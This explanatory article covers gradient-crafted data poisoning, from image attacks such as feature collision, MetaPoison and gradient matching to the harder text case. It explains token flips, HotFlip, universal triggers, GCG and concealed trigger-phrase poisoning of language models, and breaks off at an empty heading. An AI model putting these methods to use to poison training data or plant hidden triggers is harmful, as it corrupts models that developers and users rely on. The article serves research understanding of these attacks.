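# Why gradient methods that poison image data struggle on text

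## What is a gradient-crafted poison, and why does the method work on images?

A gradient-crafted poison is a training example that an attacker has used calculus to alter, so that a machine-learning model trained on it learns a behaviour the attacker chose. Much of the work on poisoning neural networks this way dates from 2017 to 2020 and concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "bird" and "dog". The method often succeeds on images. For example, an attacker who changes 500 photographs in a set of 50,000, by amounts too small to notice, can get a classifier trained on the set to label one particular bird a dog. Text has proved much harder to poison this way because a word can't be changed by a small fraction, as the brightness of a pixel can.

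Gradient-based poisoning uses the same calculus as training. A neural network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network examples with the right answers attached and measures its error as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The program moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of examples. An attacker also computes a gradient, but for the data, which shows whether making a given pixel slightly brighter would bring the trained model slightly closer to what the attacker wants.

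### The terms, with a spam filter as the example

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) gives the example of a retailer that wants a company's spam filter to treat a competitor's emails as junk. The retailer cannot alter those emails, but it can send its own to people inside the company, and these may end up in the filter's training data.

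Each email that the retailer plants is a *poison example*, a training example that someone has inserted or altered to give the trained model a chosen behaviour. If the planted emails really are junk, and anyone who checks their labels will find them correct, they are *clean-label poisons*, and the retailer doesn't need access to the labelling. The *adversarial loss* is a number that is low when the trained model behaves as the attacker wants, so here it is low when the filter is confident that the competitor's newsletter is junk.

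Suppose the retailer wanted to go further and suppress every message that contains the competitor's slogan. The slogan would then be a *trigger phrase*, a phrase that sets off the chosen behaviour when it appears in an input. The best-known image attacks use no trigger. They aim at one particular picture, the *target*, which the attacker never alters.

Modern text models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list (the vocabulary), and represent each token by an *embedding*, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. An image needs no vocabulary because it already consists of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in the popular CIFAR-10 collection, has 3,072 brightness values, each between 0 and 255.

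In these attacks, the attacker supplies only data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) calls this data poisoning, and uses the term model poisoning when the attacker also tampers with the training procedure. According to the review, many data poisoning papers still assume that the attacker knows which training procedure the victim will use.

### The bilevel problem

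Poison examples affect the adversarial loss only by way of the victim's training, which makes the attacker's problem awkward. Write $X_p$ for the poison examples, $X_c$ for the clean training data and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. The attacker wants

$$\min_{X_p \in \mathcal{C}} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(X_p)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(X_p) = \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{train}}(X_c \cup X_p;\, \theta).$$

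The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains the alterations that the attacker allows, such as those too small to see. The right side is the victim's ordinary training, which produces parameters $\theta^*$ that depend on the poison. The left side is the attacker's choice of poison, which depends on those parameters. An optimisation whose outer goal depends on the result of an inner one is called a *bilevel problem*.

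Trial and error is hopeless here, since every trial means training a model and there may be a million pixel values to try. A gradient would help, and the chain rule splits it into two factors:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{adv}}}{dX_p} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial \theta^*} \cdot \frac{d\theta^*}{dX_p}.$$

The first factor is routine to compute, but the second is difficult because it describes how the weights at the end of an entire training run change when one pixel changes.

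For some simple models, a formula gives the effect of a small change in the poison on the trained parameters. It comes from differentiating the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero where training stops. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) recounts that earlier attacks on support vector machines and logistic regression worked this way, but that the method did not extend to neural networks. The formula requires the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. It also assumes that training has reached a proper minimum, which is generally not true of a large network.

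The other route is to follow training backwards, step by step, which requires every intermediate state of the model. Even for a toy task such as reading handwritten digits, the most direct version would have to store terabytes, according to Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried to avoid this storage by running training in reverse and reconstructing each state along the way. Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) later concluded in *MetaPoison* that this method compromised simple models but not deep networks.

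The attacker also faces a problem that more computing power would not solve. Victims start training from random parameters and shuffle their data, and the attacker sees neither the starting point nor the order. Even an exact gradient for one run is therefore not quite the one the attacker needs. Huang and colleagues found that poisons tuned on a single network overfitted to that network at that stage of its training and failed to steer newly initialized ones.

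### Four ways around the full training run

*Influence functions.* Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, took over a tool from robust statistics that estimates what retraining would do without any retraining. For a small change to the input $x$ of a training example $z$, the effect on the loss at a test example is, up to a constant, the change multiplied by

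$$-\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} \; H^{-1} \; \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Starting from the right, the last factor is how each pixel changes the example's gradient with respect to the parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts that change in the gradient into a change in the parameters that training reaches. The first factor converts the change in parameters into a change in loss on the test image. The attacker therefore computes the derivatives at the trained model and assumes that its parameters are the single minimum of a strictly convex loss.

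Koh and Liang satisfied that assumption in their attack by freezing every layer of an image network except the last, which leaves only a logistic regression to train. The estimate is less reliable outside such cases. On a small non-convex network of 2,616 parameters, Koh and Liang still measured a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual effects of removing single training points. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, tested the best approximations then available on a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, dropping a random 1% of the training images each time. The correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.96 for the exact derivative. Infusion, a 2026 attack by Rosser and colleagues, still uses influence functions to perturb training examples, but it works reliably only on images, according to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026).

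*Feature collision.* Shafahi and colleagues left training out of the calculation altogether. A classifier's last layer works on a list of features that the earlier layers extract from the picture; call that list $f(x)$. The attacker picks a target image $t$ and an innocent base image $b$ from another class, and looks for

$$p = \arg\min_{x} \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|^2.$$

The first term moves the poison close to the target in the network's feature space, and the second keeps it looking like the base image to a person. If the base image is a frog, a labeller will label the poison "frog". Training on the poison then rotates the model's decision boundary so that both the poison and the nearby target fall on the frog side. In the experiments, the boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average.

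The attacker differentiates a distance between features with respect to the pixels. This relies on the large assumption that the features stay fixed while the victim trains. When Shafahi and colleagues let all the layers train, the decision boundary hardly moved. Training changed the early layers instead, so that the poison's features moved back among those of ordinary frogs. They could make the attack work only by using about 50 poisons and blending a copy of the target into each at 30% opacity.

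*Unrolling.* Huang and colleagues went back to the bilevel problem and cut the inner part short. In the simplest version, *one-step unrolling*, a single simulated gradient step stands in for the victim's whole training:

$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(X_c \cup X_p;\, \theta_0), \qquad \text{then compute } \nabla_{X_p} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1),$$

with $\alpha$ the size of the training step. Because $\theta_1$ already contains a gradient, this second calculation is a gradient through a gradient. Its result is a *second-order gradient*: the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to a poison example, through a simulated training step.

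*MetaPoison* unrolls two training steps, assuming that the gradient through those steps, at whatever stage of training the victim has reached, points in about the same direction as the gradient through the full run. Huang and colleagues cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from this truncation shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. They argue that unrolling only a few steps also keeps the poison from fitting one particular run too closely. To cover runs they could not see, they averaged over 24 networks at different stages of training and restarted each from scratch when it had trained long enough. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimated that this took as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data.

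*Gradient matching.* A little algebra on the unrolled step leads to something cheaper. Let $g_p$ be the part of the training gradient that comes from the poison examples. For a small step, and leaving aside the clean data, which the attacker does not control,

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_0 - \alpha g_p) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_0) - \alpha\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta_0),\, g_p \big\rangle.$$

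The adversarial loss falls fastest, for a $g_p$ of given length, when the poison pushes the parameters in the direction in which the target image with the attacker's label would push them. If the attacker could simply insert the mislabelled target into the training set, the victim would learn the wrong answer directly. *Gradient matching* makes innocent-looking, correctly labelled examples imitate that push. Geiping and colleagues minimise

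$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\big\langle \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta),\; \sum_i \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \delta_i, y_i; \theta) \big\rangle}{\big\| \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) \big\| \; \big\| \sum_i \nabla_\theta L(x_i + \delta_i, y_i; \theta) \big\|},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the alteration to image $x_i$ and $y_i$ its correct label. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two pushes, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 when they agree in direction and 1 when they are at right angles. A cosine ignores length, which helps because the size of gradients varies enormously over the course of training.

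The attacker still differentiates a parameter gradient with respect to pixels, but simulates no training step and needs only the poison images and one trained network. Geiping and colleagues estimate that poisoning ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, would take over 500 days of processor time with *MetaPoison*, whereas their own method took under four hours.

The attacker aligns the two gradients at one trained network, but the attack assumes that they stay aligned at all the parameters the victim's network passes through during training, which the attacker never sees. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the alignment persists and the training steps are small enough, each step also lowers the adversarial loss. They could not prove that the alignment persists, so they measured it. When an 18-layer network was trained on poisoned data, the cosine similarity between the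 two gradients stayed positive throughout training. With clean data, it soon became negative.

### The step on the pixels

Whichever stand-in for training an attacker chooses, the work on the image is much the same. Call the stand-in objective $J$. The attacker computes its gradient with respect to every pixel value, moves each value a little in the direction that lowers $J$, pushes back any value that has strayed too far from the original, and starts again:

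$$x \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the clipping operation. With a budget of $\varepsilon = 8$, a common choice, a pixel value that began at 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128 on a scale of 0 to 255. The main version of feature collision gently pulls the poison towards the base image instead of clipping as the other methods do, although Shafahi and colleagues also ran a clipped version. *MetaPoison* adds a tightly limited shift of colours.

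Images suit this loop mostly because they suit gradient methods in general. A gradient describes what happens near the current point and may be useless farther away. Any small change to a photograph produces another valid photograph, so the attacker can take a small step, recompute the gradient and correct course. The budget that keeps the change invisible to people also keeps the search close enough to the original image for the gradients to be informative.

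Small changes also add up. If $g_i$ is the slope of $J$ at pixel value $i$, the best alteration within the budget lowers $J$ by roughly $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. That sum has 3,072 terms for a single CIFAR-10 image and about a million and a half for 500 of them, so no single pixel has to contribute much. Koh and Liang found that their poisons moved by less than 1% of the typical distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but in the network's last feature layer they moved about as far as the typical distance in that layer.

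### What the attacks achieved

| Attack | What the victim trained | Images poisoned | Limit on the change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang, influence functions | Last layer only, dogs against fish | 1 of 1,800 | Within 8-bit rounding | 57% of 591 targets |
| Shafahi and colleagues, feature collision | Last layer only, dogs against fish | 1 added to 1,800 | Penalty on distance from the base image | 100% of 1,099 targets |
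| Huang and colleagues, two-step unrolling | Whole 20-layer network from scratch, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 8 of 255, plus a small colour shift | 72% |
| Geiping and colleagues, gradient matching | Whole 18-layer network from scratch, ImageNet | 0.05% | 8 of 255 | 80% |

The attacks in the first two rows are less threatening than they look. The last layer in the feature-collision experiment had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 images, so it would have fit any poison, as Shafahi and colleagues explain. Koh and Liang's changes were so slight that saving the picture as an ordinary eight-bit file would erase them. Their experiment was a good demonstration that the gradient carries the right information, but nobody could have delivered that poison by posting a photograph online.

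Training from scratch is the harder and more realistic test. Geiping and colleagues tried the feature-collision objective in their own framework against an 18-layer network, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a budget of 16. It succeeded 1.25% of the time, while gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time. That gap is far too wide to be luck, and it supports the concern that features change during training.

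However, these percentages depend on the experimental set-up. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) found that poisoning results are highly sensitive to how the test is run, and introduced a common benchmark for that reason. On that benchmark, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and a budget of 8, gradient matching with a single crafting network succeeded 45% of the time against the kind of network used to craft the poisons, and 8% of the time against a different design called VGG11. Crafting the poisons with several kinds of network raised the second figure to 35%. Data augmentation, where the victim randomly crops and flips the training images, cut the success rate of one gradient-matching attack from 100% to 32.5%. Geiping and colleagues brought it back up to 91% by also cropping and flipping during crafting and differentiating through those operations,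 which is again possible with pixels.

### Differentiating through the whole of training

The exact bilevel gradient can now be computed for deep networks, although both *MetaPoison* and *Witches' Brew* describe it as intractable. In 2025 Engstrom and colleagues computed it for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps. They call this kind of gradient a *metagradient*, meaning the gradient of a trained model's output with respect to a choice made before training, such as the learning rate, the weight of each example or the pixels of the data.

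Their algorithm, REPLAY, avoids the storage problem by saving the model's state at only a few points in the training run. When the backward pass needs a state in between, REPLAY recomputes it by restarting training from the nearest earlier saved point, which works as long as the rerun uses the same data order and random choices. The number of stored states grows with the logarithm of the number of training steps. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), computing a metagradient takes about as much compute as training itself, but Engstrom and colleagues say it takes non-trivially more than training a model once.

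For standard training routines, even the exact gradient was often infinite and generally useless as a guide, because a tiny change in the data could completely change the result of training. Engstrom and colleagues therefore altered the training routine until its outcome responded steadily to small changes, a property they call metasmoothness. They made modest alterations, such as averaging neighbouring values where the network would normally take their maximum.

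In the poisoning experiment, the attacker could modify 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%. Each round of the attack trained a new model from a random start on freshly shuffled data, computed the metagradient of the model's loss on held-out images, and changed the poison images in the direction that raised that loss. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. Under the same limits, the strongest earlier attack of this type lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. A victim would have no reason to use the smooth training routine that helps the attacker, so the experiment also tested the finished poisons on a standard routine, where accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

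This attack was meant to make the classifier worse in general, whereas each attack in the table was meant to cause one particular mistake. The attacker could set pixels to any valid value, without staying close to the original picture, and could also change the labels, so these are not clean-label poisons. The experiment does show that it is possible to compute a gradient through a full training run and use it to poison a deep network, which had been in doubt.

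The pixels and labels in that experiment are both continuous; each label is a list of probabilities that can shift by any fraction. Researchers have since applied metagradients to language models by using the weights of training examples, which are also continuous. *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (2026) computes metagradients for these weights and uses the result as a reward for a second model that writes new training text. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) also optimises example weights, and differentiates through segments of the training run to handle larger models. Neither method takes a gradient with respect to the words.

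## Why does a gradient step fail on words, and what can replace it?

Pixels are discrete too, because image files store brightness in whole numbers. An attacker who can raise or lower each value by up to 8 levels has at most 17 options per colour channel in each pixel. Most attacks on images treat brightness as continuous and round at the end, which moves each value by at most half a level. If the loss is roughly linear over this range, rounding can undo at most a sixteenth of what the full 8-level change could gain, even if every value rounds in the wrong direction.

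The evidence on rounding comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a trained model. The attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) solve the continuous problem, then round every pixel value to the nearest whole number. Rounding rarely affects an attack that shifts brightness by 10% of its range, but it can weaken attacks that make much smaller changes. According to *Walking on the Edge* (2019), some of these push an image only just across the model's decision boundary, and rounding sometimes pushes it back. To compensate, the 2016 paper adjusts the rounded image one pixel value at a time.

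Text is hard to attack because of how its options are arranged, not how many there are. With 17 levels for each of its 3,072 values, a single CIFAR-10 image has about $10^{3780}$ permitted versions. A 20-token text has only about $10^{94}$, using the 50,257-token vocabulary of the 2019 language model GPT-2. Nobody could try them all in either case, but images are easier to attack even though they have vastly more options.

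### Tokens lie far apart

Changing a pixel from level 120 to 119 or 121 barely changes the picture. Tokens can't be changed by such small amounts, because no token means "good" shifted one percent toward "bad". A token's ID number is only its position in a list, and the next entry may be an unrelated word or a fragment of one.

Embeddings give tokens positions in a space where related words often lie near each other, but that space is almost empty. The smallest version of GPT-2 uses embeddings of 768 numbers. A grid with just two points along each dimension would need about $10^{231}$ points, and the vocabulary has only 50,257 tokens. As a result, there is almost never another token a short distance away in the direction of the gradient.

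The loop of small steps and corrections that attackers use on images works less well on text, because a small step produces a vector that matches no token. The attacker can round it to the nearest token, but that is usually the original token.

### Text can cause only certain updates

A poison example acts only through the victim's training, so the attacker is in effect choosing among parameter updates. Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, compared poisoning with a more direct attack on shared training, where several participants compute gradients and send them in. A dishonest participant can send any vector, but a poisoner can cause only gradients that some training example would produce, and fewer still if the example must be a valid image. A CIFAR-10 image has far fewer values to adjust than a typical network has parameters,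 so most conceivable updates correspond to no image.

Bouaziz and colleagues tested an unusually powerful attacker, who knew the victim's current parameters and could make new poison at every training step. The attacker adjusted images until their gradients were as close as possible to a chosen malicious gradient. When 1% of each batch was poison, three of four runs diverged under plain gradient descent. The same attack slowed the training of a model that used Adam, a common algorithm that rescales each update, but couldn't wreck it.

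They then compared three sets of allowed poisons: arrays of any real numbers, valid images, and valid images close to a real one. The attack did less damage when the set was smaller.

These experiments used images, but the argument also applies to text. For a given model and label, each text causes exactly one update. Texts of 20 tokens can therefore cause at most about $10^{94}$ different updates, and only about a million of those are within one token swap of the text the attacker already has. The number of eight-bit images is also finite, but their updates lie so close together that the attacker can shift an update almost smoothly. With text, the update jumps each time a token changes. An attacker who wants an update between two available ones can only try to approximate it by combining several poison examples.

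### The victim reads text, not tokens

The attacker doesn't even fully control the tokens, because a poison example usually reaches the victim as written text, which the victim's tokeniser then splits into tokens again.

Most language models today use a tokeniser that splits text into single bytes, then merges neighbouring pieces in an order learned from which pairs occur together most often in a large body of text. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) explains that the same text therefore always gives the same tokens, but many other token sequences spell the same text. For example, "cat" might be a single token, or "c" followed by "at". The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text.

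Suppose a search settles on the token "no" followed by the token "body". Together they spell "nobody", which the tokeniser may well read as a single token with its own embedding. The victim model would then train on a token that the attacker never tested. The "nobody" example comes from Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*. They had three language models write thousands of texts in English, Japanese and Chinese, then checked which token sequences stayed the same after being converted to text and tokenised again.

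Fewer than 0.6% of tokens were affected, but one bad token is enough to change a sequence. Depending on the model, 4% to 9% of 25-token texts came back different, compared with 15% to 39% of 200-token texts.

A gradient-guided search may well do worse, because it chooses tokens for their effect on a loss, while the models that wrote those texts tend to avoid tokens that break the round trip. Yan and Murawaki looked at the 64 most probable next tokens at each point in the writing. Between 1.5% and 4% of them would have broken the round trip, but together they accounted for only 0.2% to 1.8% of the probability.

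The attacker can at least check quickly whether a token sequence stays the same when it is decoded to text and re-encoded. *Look It Up* (2026), a method for hiding a watermark in generated text, decodes and re-encodes the text after every new token, and picks another token if the length changes. The check takes about 0.7 milliseconds per token. The search in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) admits only sequences that re-encode to exactly the same tokens.

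Baser and colleagues searched for a prompt that would make a model return the answers it gave before someone edited them. On facts not used in the search, the best text prompts restored 49% of the original answers, while prompts made of freely chosen vectors restored 80%. The two searches also minimised somewhat different losses, so the gap isn't due only to the restriction to real text.

### Estimating the effect of a swap

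An attacker who can't make small changes to a token can still list the possible replacements. Replacing one token in a text of 20 allows 20 × 50,256 swaps, or about a million. (Replacing two at once allows about 480 billion.) A computer can easily rank a million swaps, but measuring the exact effect of each would require running the model a million times to change a single token. Ranking them with the gradient takes much less computation.

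Let $e_{\text{old}}$ be the embedding of the current token, $e_{\text{new}}$ that of a candidate, and $L$ the loss that the attacker wants to lower. Imagine sliding the embedding in a straight line from the old token to the new one. The total change in the loss is the slope, added up along the way:

$$L(e_{\text{new}}) - L(e_{\text{old}}) = \int_0^1 (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})^{\top}\, \nabla L\big(e_{\text{old}} + t\,(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\big)\, dt.$$

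The attacker knows the gradient only at the start of that line. Call it $g$. If the gradient stayed the same all the way along, the integral would reduce to

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})^{\top} g.$$

The estimated change in loss is the dot product of the gradient and the new embedding minus the old one. A *token flip* replaces one token with another based on this estimate.

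The image attacker makes the same assumption, but only over a few brightness levels. For text, the assumption has to hold across the whole distance between two word vectors, and the line between them passes through vectors that don't correspond to any token, so the model wasn't trained on them.

The main advantage is that this takes little computation. One forward pass through the model and one backward pass give the gradient at every position in the text, and after that each candidate takes a single dot product. Candidates for the same position share the term $e_{\text{old}}^{\top} g$, so leaving it out doesn't change their order. *CamoDocs* (2026), an attack that plants documents in the collection a language model consults for its answers, omits this term and ranks candidates by the dot product of the new embedding and the gradient. An attacker who compares swaps at different positions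 has to keep the term, because each position has its own current token and its own gradient.

### A worked example

An example with four tokens shows how rounding fails and how the token flip can fail too. Take a model with two parameters, $\theta = (1, 0)$, which gives a token with embedding $x = (a, b)$ the score $\theta \cdot x$. The poison example is one token labeled with a score of 1, so the training loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \theta \cdot x)^2$. The attacker wants training on this poison to raise the score of a target with embedding $(0, 1)$ above its current value of 0.

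The poison's own score is $a$, so the model's error on it is $1 - a$. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds the error times the embedding to the parameters:

$$\theta_1 = (1, 0) + (1 - a)\,(a, b).$$

The target's new score is the second number in $\theta_1$, which is $(1-a)b$. The attacker wants it to be high, so the adversarial loss is

$$L_{\text{adv}} = -(1 - a)\,b.$$

A poison therefore works well when the model gets it badly wrong and it also resembles the target.

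The current token is A, at $(0, 0.5)$, where the adversarial loss is −0.5. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding $(a, b)$ is $(b,\, -(1-a))$, which is $(0.5, -1)$ at A. The attacker could replace A with B, C or D.

| Token | Embedding | Update it causes to the parameters | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
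| B | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| C | (−0.5, 1) | (−0.75, 1.5) | −0.75 | −1.0 |
| D | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) | +0.25 | +0.25 |

On images, the attacker can step against the gradient. Here, a step of size 0.2 leads to $(-0.1, 0.7)$, where the loss is lower, at −0.77, but no token sits at that point. The nearest token is A, so rounding returns the attacker to where they started. The same happens with every step smaller than one-third, and repeating the step doesn't help because the gradient at A is unchanged.

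A step of 0.8 goes further, to $(-0.4, 1.3)$, where the loss is −1.82. The nearest token is now C, whose loss is −1.5, so rounding undoes some of the gain but still leaves the attacker better off than at A. Any step longer than 5.5 rounds to B, where the loss is 0 and the attacker is worse off than at the start. It is easy to pick a step size that works when four tokens can be plotted on a page, but the attacker can't plot 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions this way.

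The token flip needs no step size. B differs from A by $(1, 1.5)$, and the dot product of that difference with the gradient is $0.5 - 1.5 = -1.0$. C differs from A by $(-0.5, 0.5)$, which gives $-0.25 - 0.5 = -0.75$. The estimate ranks B first, but swapping in B raises the loss by 0.5. The model already gives B a score of exactly 1, which matches the label, so there is no error for the victim's training to correct and the parameters don't move.

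In this small example, the mistake in the estimate has a simple form. If the embedding changes by $(\delta_a, \delta_b)$, then

$$\text{true change} = \text{estimated change} + \delta_a \delta_b.$$

For the step of 0.2, the extra term is −0.02, against an estimated change of −0.25. For the swap to B, it is +1.5, enough to turn a predicted gain into a loss. For smooth losses in general, the estimate grows in proportion to the distance, while the main part of its error grows with the square of the distance. An image attacker who distrusts the gradient can therefore halve the step, which halves the error relative to the estimate, but a text attacker can't do the same because there is no word halfway to B.

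The model in the example is linear, so the estimate would be exact if the attacker only wanted an input that the current model scores higher. All of the estimate's error comes from the training step, which multiplies the model's prediction error by the embedding. The estimate can therefore be less accurate for poisoning than for an ordinary attack on the same model.

The attacker can fix this by using the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. The attacker takes the two best candidates, B and C, computes the true adversarial loss for both, gets 0 and −1.5, and keeps C. This takes two exact evaluations, and would still take two if the vocabulary had 50,257 tokens instead of four. The method still fails if the best token isn't on the shortlist, so it depends heavily on how accurate the estimate is in real models.

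### From flipped letters to shortlisted words

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the token flip as a way to fool text classifiers, and applied it first to characters. It represents each character as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that character's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the character's embedding, so the derivative with respect to any entry is the embedding of that entry's character dotted with $g$. HotFlip subtracts the old character's derivative from the new one's, which is the same formula in different notation.

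In one example, replacing the last letter of "mood" was enough to make the classifier label a story about a South African township's anniversary as science and technology instead of world news. To choose several flips in a row, HotFlip uses beam search. It keeps the few best altered texts, extends each by one more flip, and again keeps the best. It recomputes the gradient after every flip, but ranks the texts by adding up the estimated effects of their flips, without measuring the exact effect of every alternative.

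That was good enough for letters. The attack fooled a news classifier more than 90% of the time, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only mistakes made with 90% confidence. When people sorted the altered stories, their median accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

Swapping whole words can change what a text means. If "good" becomes "bad" in a film review, a classifier should change its prediction. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and were the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. With these limits, they found only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had originally got right.

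Some of that drop is due to the strict rules about meaning, so it doesn't measure only the difference between letters and words. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the spacing of embeddings also matters. A model that reads letters builds an embedding for any string, including misspellings, which fills the space more densely and makes the model easier to disrupt with a small change.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the requirement to preserve meaning and looked for a short sequence of tokens that would mislead a model when attached to any input. They averaged the gradient over a batch of inputs and used it to estimate which tokens were most promising for each position. Then, working from left to right, they chose among the candidate sequences by computing their actual loss on the batch.

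This worked very well on the models of the time. Wallace and colleagues tested it on a system that judged whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither. Among pairs where the second sentence originally followed from the first, putting the word "nobody" at the front of the second made the system label more than 99% as contradictions. They also tried ordinary gradient descent on the embeddings, with conversion back to real tokens, but the token-flip estimate converged faster.

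*AutoPrompt* (2020) set out the form of shortlist that later methods mostly follow. It searches for prompts that get a language model to perform tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review. For each replacement, it shortlists the tokens with the best estimates, runs the model once with each, and keeps the best prompt. Making the shortlist takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, so nearly all of the computation goes into running the model on the shortlisted tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests replacements drawn at random from such a shortlist and also keeps the one with the lowest true loss.

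### How often is the estimate right?

The gradient can fairly often get a good token onto a shortlist. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, compared the gradient's ranking of possible swaps with their true ranking. Their attack targeted document search engines by altering the documents, and involved no training. The gradient ranked the best token first only 9% of the time, but placed it in the top ten 58% of the time. With a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens, the size they use as an illustration, ten random guesses would include the best token about once in 3,250 attempts.

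Su and colleagues concluded that the search should make fuller use of the top-ranked candidates. The HotFlip-style search they started from picks one position at random and tests a long list of candidates there. They spread a list of the same total length over all positions, taking only the few best candidates at each, and tried lower-ranked ones only when none of those helped. Against one search model, this raised the attack's success rate by about 15% on one set of questions and 17% on another.

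A more recent test was less favorable to the gradient. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) looked for texts that strongly activate particular internal features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. For 50 of these features, they replayed earlier GCG searches. At each stage they tried 64 replacements from the gradient's shortlist and another 64 to which the model assigned high probability in context, and recorded every replacement that improved the result.

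Within the shortlist, candidates that the gradient ranked higher were hardly any more likely to be improvements. However, the top of the list accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain, because an occasional high-ranked candidate was outstanding, though most were unremarkable. It is therefore better to test many candidates than to trust the first.

The gradient estimate also ranked many real improvements near the bottom of the vocabulary, even though the model gave them high probability. Most of these undervalued tokens were punctuation and formatting. When Cardoso and colleagues drew replacements at random from the whole vocabulary, the improvements did cluster towards the top of the gradient's ranking, so the ranking is noisy but carries some information.

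The search always keeps the best candidate it has randomly drawn, so the effects of chance accumulate. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text and often got quite different results. The typical spread in final activation was a fifth of the feature's highest recorded activation on ordinary text.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found a different bias in that prompts from a GCG search contain more tokens that were rare in the model's training data than the natural prompts they imitate. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that the model may have trained too little on these tokens, which would give these tokens a stronger signal during the search. This explanation would fit the worked example, where B came first because its embedding was long and far away, which also made the estimate for B wrong.

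*TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 methods for optimising text under the same computing limit. Plain HotFlip came last, while a method that replaced the gradient with random numbers did about as well as GCG. Much of the success of these searches must therefore come from testing candidates on the real model.

In all of these measurements, the loss depends directly on the text, so testing a candidate exactly takes one run of the model. For a poison example, testing a candidate takes at least a simulated training step. Some methods skip the test, for this or other reasons. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes ways to alter a model's written reasoning so that a rival who trains on it without permission gets a worse model. One version estimates how much every possible token flip would raise the rival model's test loss,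 makes the flip with the highest estimate, and repeats. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) had already based a full poisoning attack on the same dot product, using a second-order gradient instead of the ordinary one.

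## How does the search work when the loss depends on training?

In their 2020 attack, Wallace and colleagues tried to make a chosen phrase change a model's behaviour by planting examples in its training data. One of the phrases was the title of a James Bond film. The attacker wants a model that judges film reviews to call any sentence about this film positive, however negative it is. The easiest way is to plant negative sentences about the film that are labelled positive, but a victim who notices the problem can search the data for the title and delete those examples. Wallace and colleagues therefore looked for *no-overlap poisons*, poison examples that share no token with the trigger phrase.

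Wallace and colleagues presented the attack at a computational linguistics conference in June 2021, using models that are tiny by current standards. Few later attacks have used the same kind of search, so their work remains the main evidence on how well such a search works.

### A gradient through one training step

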